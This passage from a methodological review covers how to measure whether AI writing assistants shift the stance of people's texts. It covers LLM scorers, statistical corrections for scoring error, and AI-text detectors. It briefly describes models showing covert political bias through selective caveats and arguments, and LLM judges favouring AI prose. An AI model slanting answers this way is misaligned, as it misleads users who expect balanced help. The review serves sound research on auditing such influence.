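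The results still don't contradict those of Röttger and colleagues, whose readers judged assisted writers to be more extreme. In that study, the assistants started from a writer's rating, notes or paragraph, so they had a position to argue for. Abdulhai and colleagues' participants could simply ask the assistant about money and happiness. When one did, the reply began by calling the relationship "complex and multifaceted". An assistant may argue firmly for a view it has been given but weigh both sides when it hasn't been given one.

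The share of neutral texts and the average distance from neutral can also rise together. Suppose that without an assistant, four of ten writers are neutral and the other six are 20 points from neutral. With an assistant, five are neutral and the other five are 30 points away. The share of neutral texts rises from 40% to 50%, and the average distance rises from 12 points to 15.

### What happens in a grammar edit?

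Abdulhai and colleagues also report that models changed the meaning of student essays even when asked only to correct grammar. Their example, in which Claude Haiku reversed a premise about self-driving cars, shows that this can happen, but the evidence about how often is weaker than it first appears.

In the main analysis, the models received the grammar instruction and an expert's feedback on the essay, which included comments on claims and evidence. A model that followed those comments would have changed the content for a good reason. The researchers also ran the edits without feedback and measured how far each essay's embedding moved. The average movement fell from 0.033 to 0.012 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.042 to 0.013 for GPT-5 mini, so about two thirds of the movement depended on the feedback.

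The "minimal" edits were larger, but the instruction for them was to "rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which allows more than minimal changes. Without feedback, and with a different embedding model, these rewrites moved the essays five to nine times as far as the grammar edits did.

An embedding reflects wording as well as meaning, so a large movement doesn't establish a change of stance. A small movement doesn't rule one out either. Adding "not" to a sentence may barely move its embedding, because the topic and most of the words stay the same. Someone would have to read the essays to find out whether grammar edits change stance.

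### Do scorers treat AI prose differently at equal stance?

Direct evidence is limited. The ideal experiment would have human and LLM coders score pairs of texts with the same stance, one written by a person and the other polished by a model. The closest studies measure something other than stance, such as the writer's party or the quality of the text.

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, trained classifiers to predict personal traits from writing, including political party from 710 texts from the US Congress. They then had GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 3 polish or rephrase the texts. The average F1 for party fell from 0.664 to 0.591. Guessing would give 0.490, so the classifiers lost about two fifths of their advantage over guessing.

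After the rewriting, the classifiers also labelled writers as Democrats too often, including many who were Republicans. These were clearly errors, since a person's party doesn't change when a model polishes their prose. A stance classifier could make similar errors, and an auditor would then wrongly report that the assistant had moved people to the left.

However, party is only a proxy for stance. The rewrites may have actually softened some Republican positions, and a stance classifier should then register a change. As evidence that the meaning survived, Sourati and colleagues report that 87% of the pairs of originals and rewrites in their wider collection had embedding similarities above 0.95. This suggests that the rewrites kept the topic and general content, but two texts on opposite sides of an issue can also be very similar by this measure.

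#### Models' taste for AI prose

Language models often choose text written by language models over human text. In an experiment Laurito and colleagues published in 2025, five models chose between a human and an AI description of the same product, scientific paper or film. They picked GPT-4's product descriptions 77 to 95% of the time, while people picked them 36% of the time.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed the results to test whether each model favoured its own writing. After controlling for each writer's overall appeal and each judge's general preference for AI text, the extra preference was only 1.9 percentage points (interval −0.8 to 4.6). The models mostly shared a preference for AI prose. An auditor who scores with another developer's model instead of the assistant's own may therefore leave most of the problem in place.

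Studies of other tasks report similar results. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) reports that models preferred AI summaries to human ones, including those written by other models and by smaller ones, and that the preference was stronger when the two summaries shared less wording. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) did find that models scored their own answers higher than reference judgements did, though the bias was smaller in larger models. Żatuchin reports that rewriting both answers in one style cut that bias by a third to a half.

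Much of this preference seems to come from style. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models judged sets of story constraints that they or other models had picked from a shared list, so the material contained no prose style. When the judges didn't know who had made a selection, their preference for their own disappeared. When a label described a selection as the judge's own, the score went up, even if the label was false. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) also found that labels changed scores, by amounts that depended on both the judge and the text. Hiding authorship from an LLM coder therefore requires removing it from file names too.

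All of these judges were choosing or grading text for quality, and a model could prefer a polished essay while still placing it correctly on the stance scale. But "how strongly does this text support the policy?" is close enough to "how good is this argument?" that a preference for AI prose could affect the answer. It could also affect human coders, whose ratings of extremity and clarity rose together in Röttger and colleagues' experiment. The size of the effect is unknown for both models and human coders.

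### Sentences or whole texts?

One way to reduce the influence of polish is to score each sentence separately, as Jakesch and colleagues did. A coder who has to decide whether one claim is for or against a policy has less chance to be carried along by a fluent essay. For mixed text, this also makes it possible to score the assistant's sentences and the writer's sentences separately. But sentence scores have a blind spot. Here is an invented post about charging drivers to enter a city centre:

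> The charge would prevent deaths from air pollution, although drivers would have to register online. Buses would run faster, although the new signs might look ugly. The money would pay for safer crossings, although building them would take a few months.

Each sentence gives one argument for the charge and one against, so a coder could label all three "both" and the post would score zero. But the post as a whole clearly favours the charge, because the benefits it lists are large, the drawbacks are trivial, and it leaves out low-paid workers who have to drive and shops that might lose customers. If an assistant had chosen these arguments, a sentence-level audit would miss its influence.

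*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) describes a related problem, covert political bias. A model might add caveats to one side's arguments or examine one side's claims more harshly. Each choice can be defended, and the bias shows only across many answers. Accurate, neutral facts can also favour one side if they are the ones that side would have picked. The Grok audit would have missed some bias of this kind because GPT-5.4 judged each claim alone.

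Sentence scores also depend on punctuation. Suppose someone writes, "It keeps families in touch. It wastes time. It spreads lies." On Jakesch and colleagues' scale, the average is −0.33. If an assistant joins the first two sentences with "but", the labels become "both" and "bad", and the average falls to −0.5 even though the post makes the same claims. Assistants often combine short sentences, so this difference could appear throughout an audit.

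Scoring the whole text avoids this problem and reflects the balance of arguments, but polish can affect the score more. Coders can also overlook omissions, since someone who has never heard the argument about low-paid workers won't notice that it is absent.

A third option is to list the main arguments on each side before the audit and record which ones appear in each text. For the post about the charge, the record would include three major benefits and none of the major drawbacks. Joining two sentences or smoothing the prose wouldn't change this record. The record doesn't show how strongly the writer takes a side, so it works best alongside a whole-text score. If the assisted texts score as more favourable and also contain more of the favourable arguments, polish alone probably doesn't explain the difference. If only the score has changed, the auditor should have people compare some of the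 originals and rewrites before calling it a change of stance.

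## How do coding errors distort an estimate of influence?

A scorer's mistakes can shrink an assistant's measured influence, exaggerate it, or produce an effect where there was none. Which of these happens depends largely on whether the scorer makes the same mistakes on assisted and unassisted text.

### When the errors are equal

Suppose a scorer sorts posts into those that favour a policy and those that don't. Its sensitivity is the share of favourable posts that it labels "favour", and its specificity is the share of the other posts that it labels "not in favour". If *t* is the true share of favourable posts, then

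measured share = sensitivity × t + (1 − specificity) × (1 − t)

The first part counts the favourable posts that the scorer recognises, and the second counts the other posts that it wrongly labels "favour". Rearranging gives

measured share = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × t

If both rates are the same for assisted and unassisted posts, the term (1 − specificity) cancels when we subtract one measured share from the other:

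measured difference = true difference × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Statisticians call this multiplier Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect scorer and 0 for one that guesses. When sensitivity and specificity are both 0.85, it is 0.70. If an assistant then raises the true share from 50% to 60%, the measured share rises only from 50% to 57%. Detecting a 7-point shift instead of a 10-point one takes about twice as many posts.

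A scorer can misread a favourable post in only one direction when there are two labels, but in either direction on a scale from 0 to 100. Errors that average zero do not change the directional shift. Differences still shrink if the scorer compresses the scale. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) note in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that language models tend to avoid extreme categories. A scorer that squeezed the range 0–100 into 20–80 would shrink every difference by 40%.

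Random errors distort extremity, the distance from a neutral score of 50, because distance can't be negative. Suppose an assistant moves a neutral post from 50 to 60, and the scorer is always 10 points too high or too low, equally often. The original scores 40 or 60, both 10 points from neutral. The new version scores 50 or 70, which is 0 or 20 points from neutral, or 10 on average. The measured directional shift is correctly +10 on average, but the measured extremity shift averages zero instead of 10. Averaging several independent ratings before calculating the distance reduces this problem.

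### When the errors differ

Suppose the assistant has no influence, and half the posts in each group favour the policy. The scorer is slightly more likely to label assisted posts "favour" than unassisted ones.

| Per 100 posts, 50 of them favourable | Unassisted | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Specificity | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Favourable posts labelled "favour" | 42.5 | 46 |
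| Other posts labelled "favour" | 7.5 | 10 |
| Measured share in favour | 50% | 56% |
| Accuracy | 85% | 86% |

The scorer has created a 6-point effect, although it is slightly more accurate on the assisted posts. Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, but the measured share is distorted only when missed and wrongly added posts don't cancel out. The scorer misses 7.5 of the unassisted posts and wrongly adds 7.5, so the count stays correct. It misses 4 of the assisted posts and wrongly adds 10, so the count is 6 too high.

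The same error rates can also reverse a real effect. If the assistant had lowered true support from 50% to 45%, this scorer would have measured 52.4%, an apparent rise.

Collecting more posts doesn't remove the false effect. With 10,000 in each group, its 95% interval runs from about 4.6 to 7.4 points, which looks like strong evidence of a real effect. In a simulation in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023), 95% intervals based on a scorer with 90% accuracy contained the true value only 40% of the time. The paper also reports a test of a language model on real texts labelled for misinformation. The model labelled 78% of them correctly, but its estimate of the share containing misinformation was off by 9 points.

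Error rates can differ because the scorer reacts to polish, and also because the assistant may make favourable posts more emphatic and therefore easier to recognise.

### One writer or many

An audit can detect an average shift that is invisible in most individual texts. Röttger and colleagues found a shift of 4.5 points in perceived extremity. If we assume, for illustration, that the differences between paired texts are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20, a shift of that size means the assisted version scores higher in only about 59% of pairs, compared with 50% if the assistant had no effect.

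The number of pairs needed to detect the average shift is

pairs = ((1.96 + 0.84) × standard deviation ÷ shift)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, which means detecting a real shift of this size four times out of five. They sum to 2.8, so the result is (2.8 × 20 ÷ 4.5)², or about 155 pairs.

Pairs vary partly because of scoring error and partly because the assistant affects writers differently. Suppose each accounts for half the variance. Scoring error could then change one writer's difference by up to about 28 points in either direction, so a difference of 10 or 15 points in a single pair tells us little. A perfect scorer would halve the number of pairs needed, to about 78. Even then, the assisted version would score higher in only about 62% of pairs, because the assistant really would have moved the other writers the opposite way.

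Kucuk and colleagues found a similar pattern in articles by cognitive scientists. On a measure of how much an article treats mathematical models as real descriptions of the brain, articles on perception and movement scored an average of 8.8 points higher than those on higher-level thinking. The difference was 0.6 standard deviations and highly statistically significant. But if the scores are roughly normal, a random article from the first group would outscore a random one from the second only about two times in three.

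A study with 155 pairs would be as likely to detect a false shift of 4.5 points as a real one, so differential error needs its own correction.

### Inverting the error rates

Most corrections use a reference sample, a set of texts that people have labelled with special care. In the Rogan–Gladen method, which comes from epidemiology, the auditor uses this sample to estimate the scorer's sensitivity and specificity, then solves the first equation for the true share:

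true share = (measured share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the assisted posts in the table, this gives (0.56 + 0.80 − 1) ÷ 0.72, or 50%. The estimate for the unassisted posts is also 50%, so the false effect disappears. With three or more labels, the auditor needs an error matrix, which shows how often texts with each true label receive each label. Inverting the matrix converts the measured shares into estimates of the true shares.

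This method assumes that the error rates in the reference sample also apply to the texts being corrected. If the auditor had estimated the rates from unassisted posts only, the corrected share for assisted posts would have been (0.56 + 0.85 − 1) ÷ 0.70, or 58.6%. The correction would have increased the false effect from 6 points to 8.6.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that this can happen with real data. The study compared two language models' answers to exam questions, using other models as graders. In biology, one grader had a J of 0.09 for the first model's answers and 0.38 for the second's. Correcting both models' biology results with the same error rates made the estimated difference between them clearly negative, although the true difference was positive.

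Fiedler recommends reporting J for each group and the gap between the two values. The gap is a useful warning, but as Fiedler acknowledges, a small one doesn't justify assuming that both groups have the same error rates. In the table above, J is similar for unassisted posts (0.70) and assisted posts (0.72) because one group's higher sensitivity offsets its lower specificity. An auditor should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately between the groups.

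Dividing by J also magnifies random error. If J is 0.2, any uncertainty in the measured share becomes five times as large. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in the error rates, and a way of choosing reference texts that narrows the interval.

### Subtracting the average error

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, doesn't require sensitivity or specificity. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, estimate the scorer's average error from the reference sample and subtract it:

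corrected average = scorer's average on the large sample − average of (scorer's score − reference score) on the reference sample

Suppose an LLM coder scores 1,100 posts from people who wrote alone and 1,100 from other people who used an assistant. Careful readers also score 100 randomly chosen posts from each group, leaving 1,000 in each with only the LLM coder's score.

| | Unassisted | Assisted | Difference |
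|---|---|---|---|
| LLM coder's average, 1,000 posts | 58 | 67 | +9 |
| LLM coder's average, 100 reference posts | 57 | 68 | |
| Readers' average, same 100 posts | 55 | 61 | |
| LLM coder's average error | +2 | +7 | |
| Corrected average | 58 − 2 = 56 | 67 − 7 = 60 | +4 |

The LLM coder overstated support in both groups, but by 5 points more in the assisted posts. Correcting for this difference reduces the estimated influence from 9 points to 4. If the auditor had combined the reference samples and subtracted the average error of 4.5 points from both groups, the estimate would have stayed at 9.

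The uncertainty in each corrected average comes from both samples:

standard error = √(variance of the scorer's errors ÷ reference posts + variance of the scorer's scores ÷ other posts)

If the errors have a standard deviation of 12 and the scores have a standard deviation of 25, the standard error for each group is √(144/100 + 625/1,000), or 1.44 points. The 95% interval for the influence is then 4 ± 4.0. The 200 posts that people read would alone have given 6 ± 6.9, assuming the readers' scores also have a standard deviation of 25. The LLM coder alone would have given 9 ± 2.2, which is a narrower interval, but 5 of those 9 points are scoring error.

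PPI works whatever errors the scorer makes, but the reference posts must be a random sample of the posts they represent. If the same people write both versions, readers should score both posts in each pair they check, so that the auditor can apply the correction to the change within each pair.

A poor scorer can make PPI less precise than human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) reduces this risk by changing how much weight the scorer gets:

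corrected average = readers' average + λ × (scorer's average on the large sample − scorer's average on the reference sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the scorer. The method estimates the value of λ that gives the most precise result.

### Correcting each text before a regression

Auditors often want to account for topic or length when they compare assisted and unassisted texts. Design-based supervised learning, or DSL, which Egami and colleagues developed, produces a corrected score for each text that they can use in a regression. A model first predicts the expert label from the scorer's label and other information. Texts that no expert labelled keep this prediction. For the others,

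corrected score = prediction + (expert label − prediction) ÷ probability that an expert would label this text

Suppose the model gives each of ten similar posts a score of 0.7, where 1 means "favour" and 0 means "not in favour", but the correct label for all ten is 0. An expert labels one of them, chosen at random. Its corrected score is 0.7 + (0 − 0.7) ÷ 0.1, or −6.3. The other nine posts keep their scores of 0.7, so the average of all ten is exactly zero, although −6.3 makes no sense as a description of one post.

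The auditor must give every text a known, nonzero chance of being checked, so checking only the posts that look suspicious would break the method. The probabilities can vary, though, so experts can check more of the difficult posts. *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues, 2024) describes confidence-driven inference, which uses the language model's confidence to help choose which texts people label. This method reduced the number of human labels needed by more than 25% in tests on politeness, stance and bias.

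### Modelling the coders

When several coders score overlapping sets of texts, a model like Luo and colleagues' can estimate each coder's tilt without a reference sample. A simple version for an audit is

score = stance of the text + coder's tilt + coder's extra tilt if the text is assisted + random error

Comparing coders can show that one favours assisted prose more than another does, but not how much they favour it on average. If every coder adds 5 points to assisted texts, the estimate of the assistant's influence will be 5 points too high, because the scores will be the same as if the assistant had moved the texts by those 5 points.

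The 1979 Dawid–Skene model gives each coder a separate error matrix and treats the true label as unknown. It infers the error rates from how often coders agree, assuming that they make mistakes independently. Suppose half the posts are favourable and each of three coders has a sensitivity equal to its specificity. The correlation between two coders' labels is then the product of their J values. If the three correlations are 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42, and every coder does better than chance, the J values must be 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. A third coder is essential because two would give only one correlation from which to estimate two J values.

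If the scorers share mistakes, they will agree more often and the model will overestimate their accuracy. This is a serious concern with language models because three of them mislabelled many of the same kind of abortion tweets in the earlier example.

*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) relaxes the assumption of independence. Its method also uses three or more imperfect scorers, but lets their error rates vary with observed features of the text, such as its embedding. It could allow for three models that all become more lenient as prose gets smoother. However, the models' mistakes would still have to be independent among equally smooth texts with the same true stance. With a fourth scorer, researchers can test whether this assumption fits the data, though passing the test doesn't prove it. Egami and Shin recommend choosing models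 from different families, which may reduce shared errors but can't rule them out.

### How much labelling do the corrections save?

A correction is only worth using if it gives a more precise estimate than the human labels alone. The table shows how many human labels each method needs in the two-label case to match the precision of 100 human labels used alone. The figures are calculated from the variance formulas in Chen and colleagues' paper, assuming that half the posts are favourable, sensitivity equals specificity, and the supply of machine-scored posts is unlimited.

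| Scorer's accuracy | Rogan–Gladen | PPI | PPI++ with the best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 525 | 120 | 84 |
| 85% | 104 | 60 | 51 |
| 95% | 23 | 20 | 19 |

With PPI++, a scorer that is 85% accurate roughly halves the labelling needed, but with Rogan–Gladen it saves nothing. At 70% accuracy, ordinary PPI is worse than ignoring the scorer, and even PPI++ with the best λ saves only 16 labels. Rogan–Gladen can still reduce labelling if the auditor reuses one set of error rates for many groups, but an audit of AI influence can seldom assume that the error rates are the same across groups.

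The last column is slightly optimistic because the auditor has to estimate λ from the data. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that, for normally distributed scores, PPI++ beats human labels alone only when the reference sample is large enough. If the scorer's output is unrelated to the human scores, PPI++ always does worse.

In tests on real texts, DSL also helped more when the scorer was more accurate. Egami and colleagues used 100 expert labels per dataset to estimate how common a category was. For misinformation, where the language model was 78% accurate, DSL reduced the typical error from 5.0 points with expert labels alone to 4.3. For toxicity, where the model was 57% accurate, the error fell only from 5.0 to 4.9. In both cases, about 95% of DSL's intervals contained the true value, as they should.

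Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025) reported less favourable results in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, which compared DSL and PPI on four datasets using labels from four language models. DSL usually gave the smaller error, but on a misinformation dataset it did worse than expert labels alone at every sample size. The researchers could not explain this, and agreement between the models and experts did not predict it. Both methods became unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels.

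Baumann and colleagues tested DSL and confidence-driven inference on their hypotheses about differences between groups of texts. Mixing human and LLM labels without a correction produced a false difference in 30 to 38% of the cases where none existed. The corrections greatly reduced that rate but raised the rate of missed real differences by up to 60 percentage points. Some of this increase is unavoidable, because the uncorrected analysis finds more differences partly by understating uncertainty. Using only 100 human labels gave a false difference rate of around 10%, and using only 1,000 human labels gave the best balance between false and missed differences.

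An auditor who can obtain several hundred human scores per group should therefore calculate the human-only estimate first. A correction helps if it clearly narrows the interval. If the corrected and human-only estimates differ by more than chance would explain, the auditor should check the sampling and the calculation, because both estimates should measure the same thing.

### Errors in the reference labels

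Corrections based on a reference sample bring the estimate closer to what the reference labels would have shown, so any bias in those labels remains. In the PPI example, suppose the careful readers also gave assisted posts 3 extra points for their polish. The corrected estimate would still be about +4, but the true influence would be about +1. Adding more reference posts would make the estimate more precise without removing this bias.

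*Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) simulates how human coders' mistakes affect the estimate of a regression coefficient whose true value is 1. With the majority label from two coders as the reference, design-based supervised learning (DSL) greatly underestimated the coefficient, and none of the 95% intervals contained the true value. Taking a majority didn't solve the problem because the coders tended to make mistakes on the same difficult texts.

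Their solution is to have an expert review a random part of the human-labelled sample. Texts that coders disagree on can have a higher chance of review, but texts they agree on need some chance too, because coders can make the same mistake. The method first uses the expert's decisions to correct the human labels, then uses those corrected labels to correct the automated ones. This removed the bias in the simulations. Compared with using only the expert-reviewed texts, it also reduced the typical error by 17% in the easiest scenario, 10% in a more realistic one, and almost nothing in the hardest.

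The expert's decisions then become the standard, so any bias in them carries over into the result. Coders' politics or a shared liking for fluent prose could therefore still affect it. Nakamura and colleagues raise the more basic objection that most of these corrections assume each text has one right label, which an ambiguous post may not have.

In an audit of how the public perceives assisted writers, readers' reactions to polished writing don't distort the estimate, because they are part of the effect being measured. The right reference readers for such an audit are a random sample of the public.

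## What can be learned from finished texts alone?

Corrections for scoring error help only an auditor who knows which texts people wrote with an assistant. Someone who downloads posts from a public platform usually doesn't know this. They have no drafts, no record of the assistant's suggestions and no comparison group that wrote alone. They could look for machine-written passages and score their stance, but even a perfect detector would miss part of the influence, because suggestions also affect what people type themselves.

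### Influence on words that people type themselves

Bhat and colleagues measured this in the logs of Jakesch and colleagues' experiment. Of the 1,291 sessions they kept, 462 came from people who wrote alone, 423 from people whose assistant favoured social media and 406 from people whose assistant criticised it. The researchers identified 20 topics, such as addiction, loneliness and global connections, and had GPT-4o label the essays and suggestions by topic. They then tested how well the suggestions predicted the essays.

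| Predictor | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Topic's share of the suggestions | Topic's share of the essays | 0.64 points per point (R² = 0.85) |
| Topic's share of the suggestions | Topic's share of self-typed text | 0.24 points per point (R² = 0.51) |
| Number of suggestions seen on a topic | Words on the topic in the essay | 4.43 more words per suggestion |
| Number of suggestions seen on a topic | Self-typed words on the topic | 1.95 more words per suggestion |
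| Seeing any suggestion on a topic | Any text on the topic | Odds 3.97 times as high |
| Seeing any suggestion on a topic | Any self-typed text on the topic | Odds 1.65 times as high |

Each suggestion was associated with 4.43 extra words, of which writers had typed 1.95 (44%) themselves. A detector that labelled every word correctly would count the typed words as human.

These regressions don't isolate the assistant's influence. Friends and family, for example, are a common topic in discussions of social media, so they would appear often in both suggestions and essays even if writers ignored every suggestion. The people who wrote alone provide a better baseline. Compared with them, people with the favourable assistant wrote more about global connections, and people with the critical one wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness. An auditor who had only the assisted essays couldn't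 have made this comparison.

An auditor who finds machine-written words can also overestimate the AI's influence. One participant said the suggestions were "along the lines of what I was thinking". Accepting such a suggestion may save typing without changing the essay's stance. The same participant accepted the sentence "overall, social media is good for society" but deleted "overall", unsure whether the positives outweighed the negatives. That deletion reflected the writer's own judgement, but no detector can find it in the finished text.

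### How well do detectors find AI passages?

AI detectors look for patterns of wording that are more common in model output than in human writing. They are much worse at detecting light edits than heavy ones. *SnapJudge* (2026) reports how often two detectors flagged human texts that a language model had polished to different degrees.

| Polishing requested | EditLens-Llama | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
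| Major | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| Minor | 12.9% | 6.4% |
| Extremely minor | 7.8% | 4.6% |
| 10% of sentences | 6.1% | 3.4% |

Even a light edit can change a text's stance. The grammar correction that reversed a student's premise about self-driving cars changed only a few words, and a detector would probably have missed it.

Some newer detectors try to locate AI edits within a text. *MixDetect* (Bao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to estimate whether an AI changed each word and how much. Given a random edited word and a random unedited word, the model scores the edited one higher 88.5% of the time. It also distinguishes AI revision from human revision. On 86 essays, the average score was 0.011 both before and after people revised them, but 0.594 for AI-revised versions.

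The model can't mark deletions, because a deleted word has no position in the finished text. This is a serious limitation for measuring stance, since nothing remains to flag if an assistant cuts a word like "might". Human editing also makes the assistant's words harder to find. When professional writers edited AI-generated texts, the score fell in 97% of cases. It fell by 0.309 in the passages they edited and by 0.106 in those they left alone. An assistant's sentence can therefore look more human just because the writer changed the sentences around it.

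Other tests measure how well models or people can find the boundaries between human and AI passages. In *C-HAT-Bench* (2026), which uses Chinese texts, one model's F1 score for finding boundaries was 0.341 when AI had filled in a large part of the text. In another condition, the score fell to 0.004, and the model found no boundary in 70.9% of the texts. *Fine-Grained Detection of AI-Generated Text Using Sentence-Level Segmentation* (2025) cites an experiment in which readers looked for the one point where a text switched between human and AI writing, and found it only 23.4% of the time.

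*LLMTrace* (2025) notes that several earlier benchmarks contain only one switch between human and AI writing per text. Real co-writing is usually more mixed, and an essay written with autocomplete can switch every few words. Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, therefore recorded how 99 people wrote more than 350 texts, including every edit and prompt. Their records show whether each word came from the person, the AI or both, as when an AI corrects a word that a person typed.

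Even with such records, researchers can disagree about which texts count as AI-generated. Dycke and colleagues describe seven definitions. One labels a whole document by its share of AI words, another labels each sentence, and a third depends on whether the wording resembles human writing, whoever produced it. Detectors often did well under some definitions and poorly under others. The definition closest to what a stance audit needs depends on the prompt behind each sentence, so it could separate a request for arguments from a request to fix the spelling, but published texts don't come with their prompts.

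### Estimating the share of AI-assisted text

Researchers can estimate how much AI-assisted text a large collection contains without reliably classifying any single document. The Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sampled 10,000 English-language webpages from each of 49 snapshots of the web between January 2021 and July 2026. It tested each page with Open Pangram, the detector called EditLens-Llama above. In the July 2026 sample, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI writing or editing. The figure was 35% among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, but only 10 to 15% of all pages had a date.

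Pew Research Center also ran 62,370 of the pages through a commercial detector from the same company. The two detectors agreed on 96% of pages, but kappa was only 0.61. If they flagged equal numbers of pages, only about 63% of the pages flagged by one were also flagged by the other. Their estimates of the overall share were reasonably close, because disagreements about individual pages can cancel out in a total.

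In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) corrected for detector errors in a study of 5.1 million web pages in many languages. They ran Open Pangram on all the pages and also ran Binoculars on those containing English. To estimate false positives, they assumed that pages collected before 2022 contained almost no AI text, so nearly every flag on them was a mistake. They used labelled benchmarks to estimate how often the detectors missed AI text. They then combined these error rates in a statistical model, which works much like the Rogan–Gladen method but allows the rates to vary with features such as language and page length.

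The estimate for August 2026 was about 24% of all pages, and 32.8% of pages entirely in English, more than three times Pew's 10%. Visokay and colleagues criticise Pew for reporting an uncorrected share, but a simple correction doesn't explain the difference. If Open Pangram wrongly flags 1% of human pages and catches 72% of AI pages, Pew's 10% becomes only about 13%. The corrected share would reach 32.8% only if the detector had missed around 70% of the AI pages in Pew's sample.

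Pew seems to have used a stricter threshold than Visokay and colleagues. Its detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, while theirs flagged 4.5% of early English-only pages. The two studies also processed the pages differently, and Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text. Both studies show a clear rise, but an auditor shouldn't treat either share as exact.

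Trends in detected AI text can also mislead, because detectors work better on longer texts. The share of pages with at least 300 words rose from 49% to 54% over the period that Visokay and colleagues studied. Without an adjustment for length, a detector would have detected more AI text even if its true share had stayed the same.

Counting words typical of AI writing is simpler but less reliable. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) reports that "notably" appears 27 times as often in AI-edited text as in human text. But in Bestvater and colleagues' data, the share of .com pages with signs of AI rose from 3.8% to 9.4% between early 2024 and early 2026, while a set of such words barely became more common, so anyone who counted only those words would have concluded that AI writing had levelled off.

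None of these methods measures stance. An auditor could compare the stance of flagged and unflagged posts, but the two groups of writers may have held different views before any of them used an assistant. The flagged posts will also include some human writing, and detectors flag some kinds of human writing more often than others. Open Pangram, for example, wrongly flagged 28.5% of pages from before 2022 that mixed English with another language.

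### Does similarity to the assistant's text show influence?

If an auditor knows or can guess what the assistant suggested, they can measure how closely the finished text resembles it. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) tested this with 47 people who wrote about an O. Henry short story. Each person did an analytical task and a creative one, and saw an AI suggestion for one of them. The researchers also compared the unassisted texts with the suggestion other participants had seen, which shows how much similarity arises without exposure to it.

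| Measure | Saw no suggestion | Saw the suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Shared vocabulary | 0.093 | 0.108 |
| Similar sentence structure | 0.025 | 0.042 |
| Similar meaning, from embeddings | 0.642 | 0.676 |
| Matching tone | 0.040 | 0.092 |

The similarity in meaning was almost as high for people who had never seen the suggestion, because everyone was writing about the same story. The difference was not statistically significant. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a text whose writer saw the suggestion would score higher than one whose writer did not in only about 60% of pairs. A high score for one text is therefore very weak evidence that its writer saw the suggestion.

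The other three measures did rise significantly, so they can be used to detect that a group borrowed from the assistant. Most of the increase came from the analytical task, where the suggestion was a complete answer, while in the creative task it was only an outline. Because the task and the type of suggestion changed together, the experiment can't show which made the difference.

Borrowing is also different from a change of stance. In the analytical task, participants had to say whether Bob, a character in a story, was wise or misguided to keep a twenty-year-old appointment with a friend. The suggestion quoted three passages from the story and called his wait a "tragic misjudgment". A participant who used the same passages to defend Bob would have scored high on shared vocabulary despite taking the opposite side. None of the four measures records which side a participant took. To measure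 influence on stance, the researchers could have counted how many people in each group called Bob misguided.

Similarity can also miss influence. Of the 37 people who said they had used the suggestion, 22 said it gave them direction, and only 10 mentioned wording or paraphrasing. If someone takes a conclusion from an assistant and argues for it in their own words, their text may share few words with the suggestion.

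### Comparing texts from before and after

An auditor who knows when a platform introduced an assistant can compare the stance of posts from before and after that date. This doesn't require a detector, and it captures any influence the assistant had on words people typed themselves. But the change in the average could be small. If 24% of posts involve an assistant that moves each of them by 5 points, the average moves by only 1.2 points. With a standard deviation of 25, detecting that shift would take about 6,800 posts from each period. A large platform could easily supply them, but other things can also move public opinion by 1.2 points.

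News is the most obvious other explanation for a change in stance after a platform introduces an assistant. A scandal in the same month could change what everyone writes, with or without the assistant. Comparing the platform with a similar one that has no assistant can help separate the effect of the news from that of the assistant, as long as the news affects both groups of users in the same way.

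The mix of users may also change. Suppose a policy's supporters write posts with an average stance score of 70, and its opponents write posts with an average of 30. If supporters grow from 50% to 60% of the writers, the overall average rises from 50 to 54 even though nobody has changed their stance. Following the same accounts over time avoids this problem, but those accounts may not represent newer users.

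People may also choose assistants that share their views. In Bhat and colleagues' interviews, a participant who disliked social media found suggestions from an assistant that favoured it "rather annoying". They had to keep the assistant for the experiment, but on a real platform they might have turned it off. The remaining users would then tend to agree with the assistant, so their posts would favour the same side even if it had no influence on them. Comparing each person's posts before and after they started using the assistant is better, but people may start using one just as their views or interests are changing.

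Human writing style is changing as well. Slashdot's *Is ChatGPT Changing How You're Writing?* (2026) quotes Bestvater as saying that some people now avoid em dashes so that their writing doesn't look like AI. The psychologist Roger Kreuz sees the opposite tendency, with people picking up words that are common in model output from what they read and hear. Either change could affect a scorer that reacts to style, and the auditor might then mistake a change in style for a change in stance.

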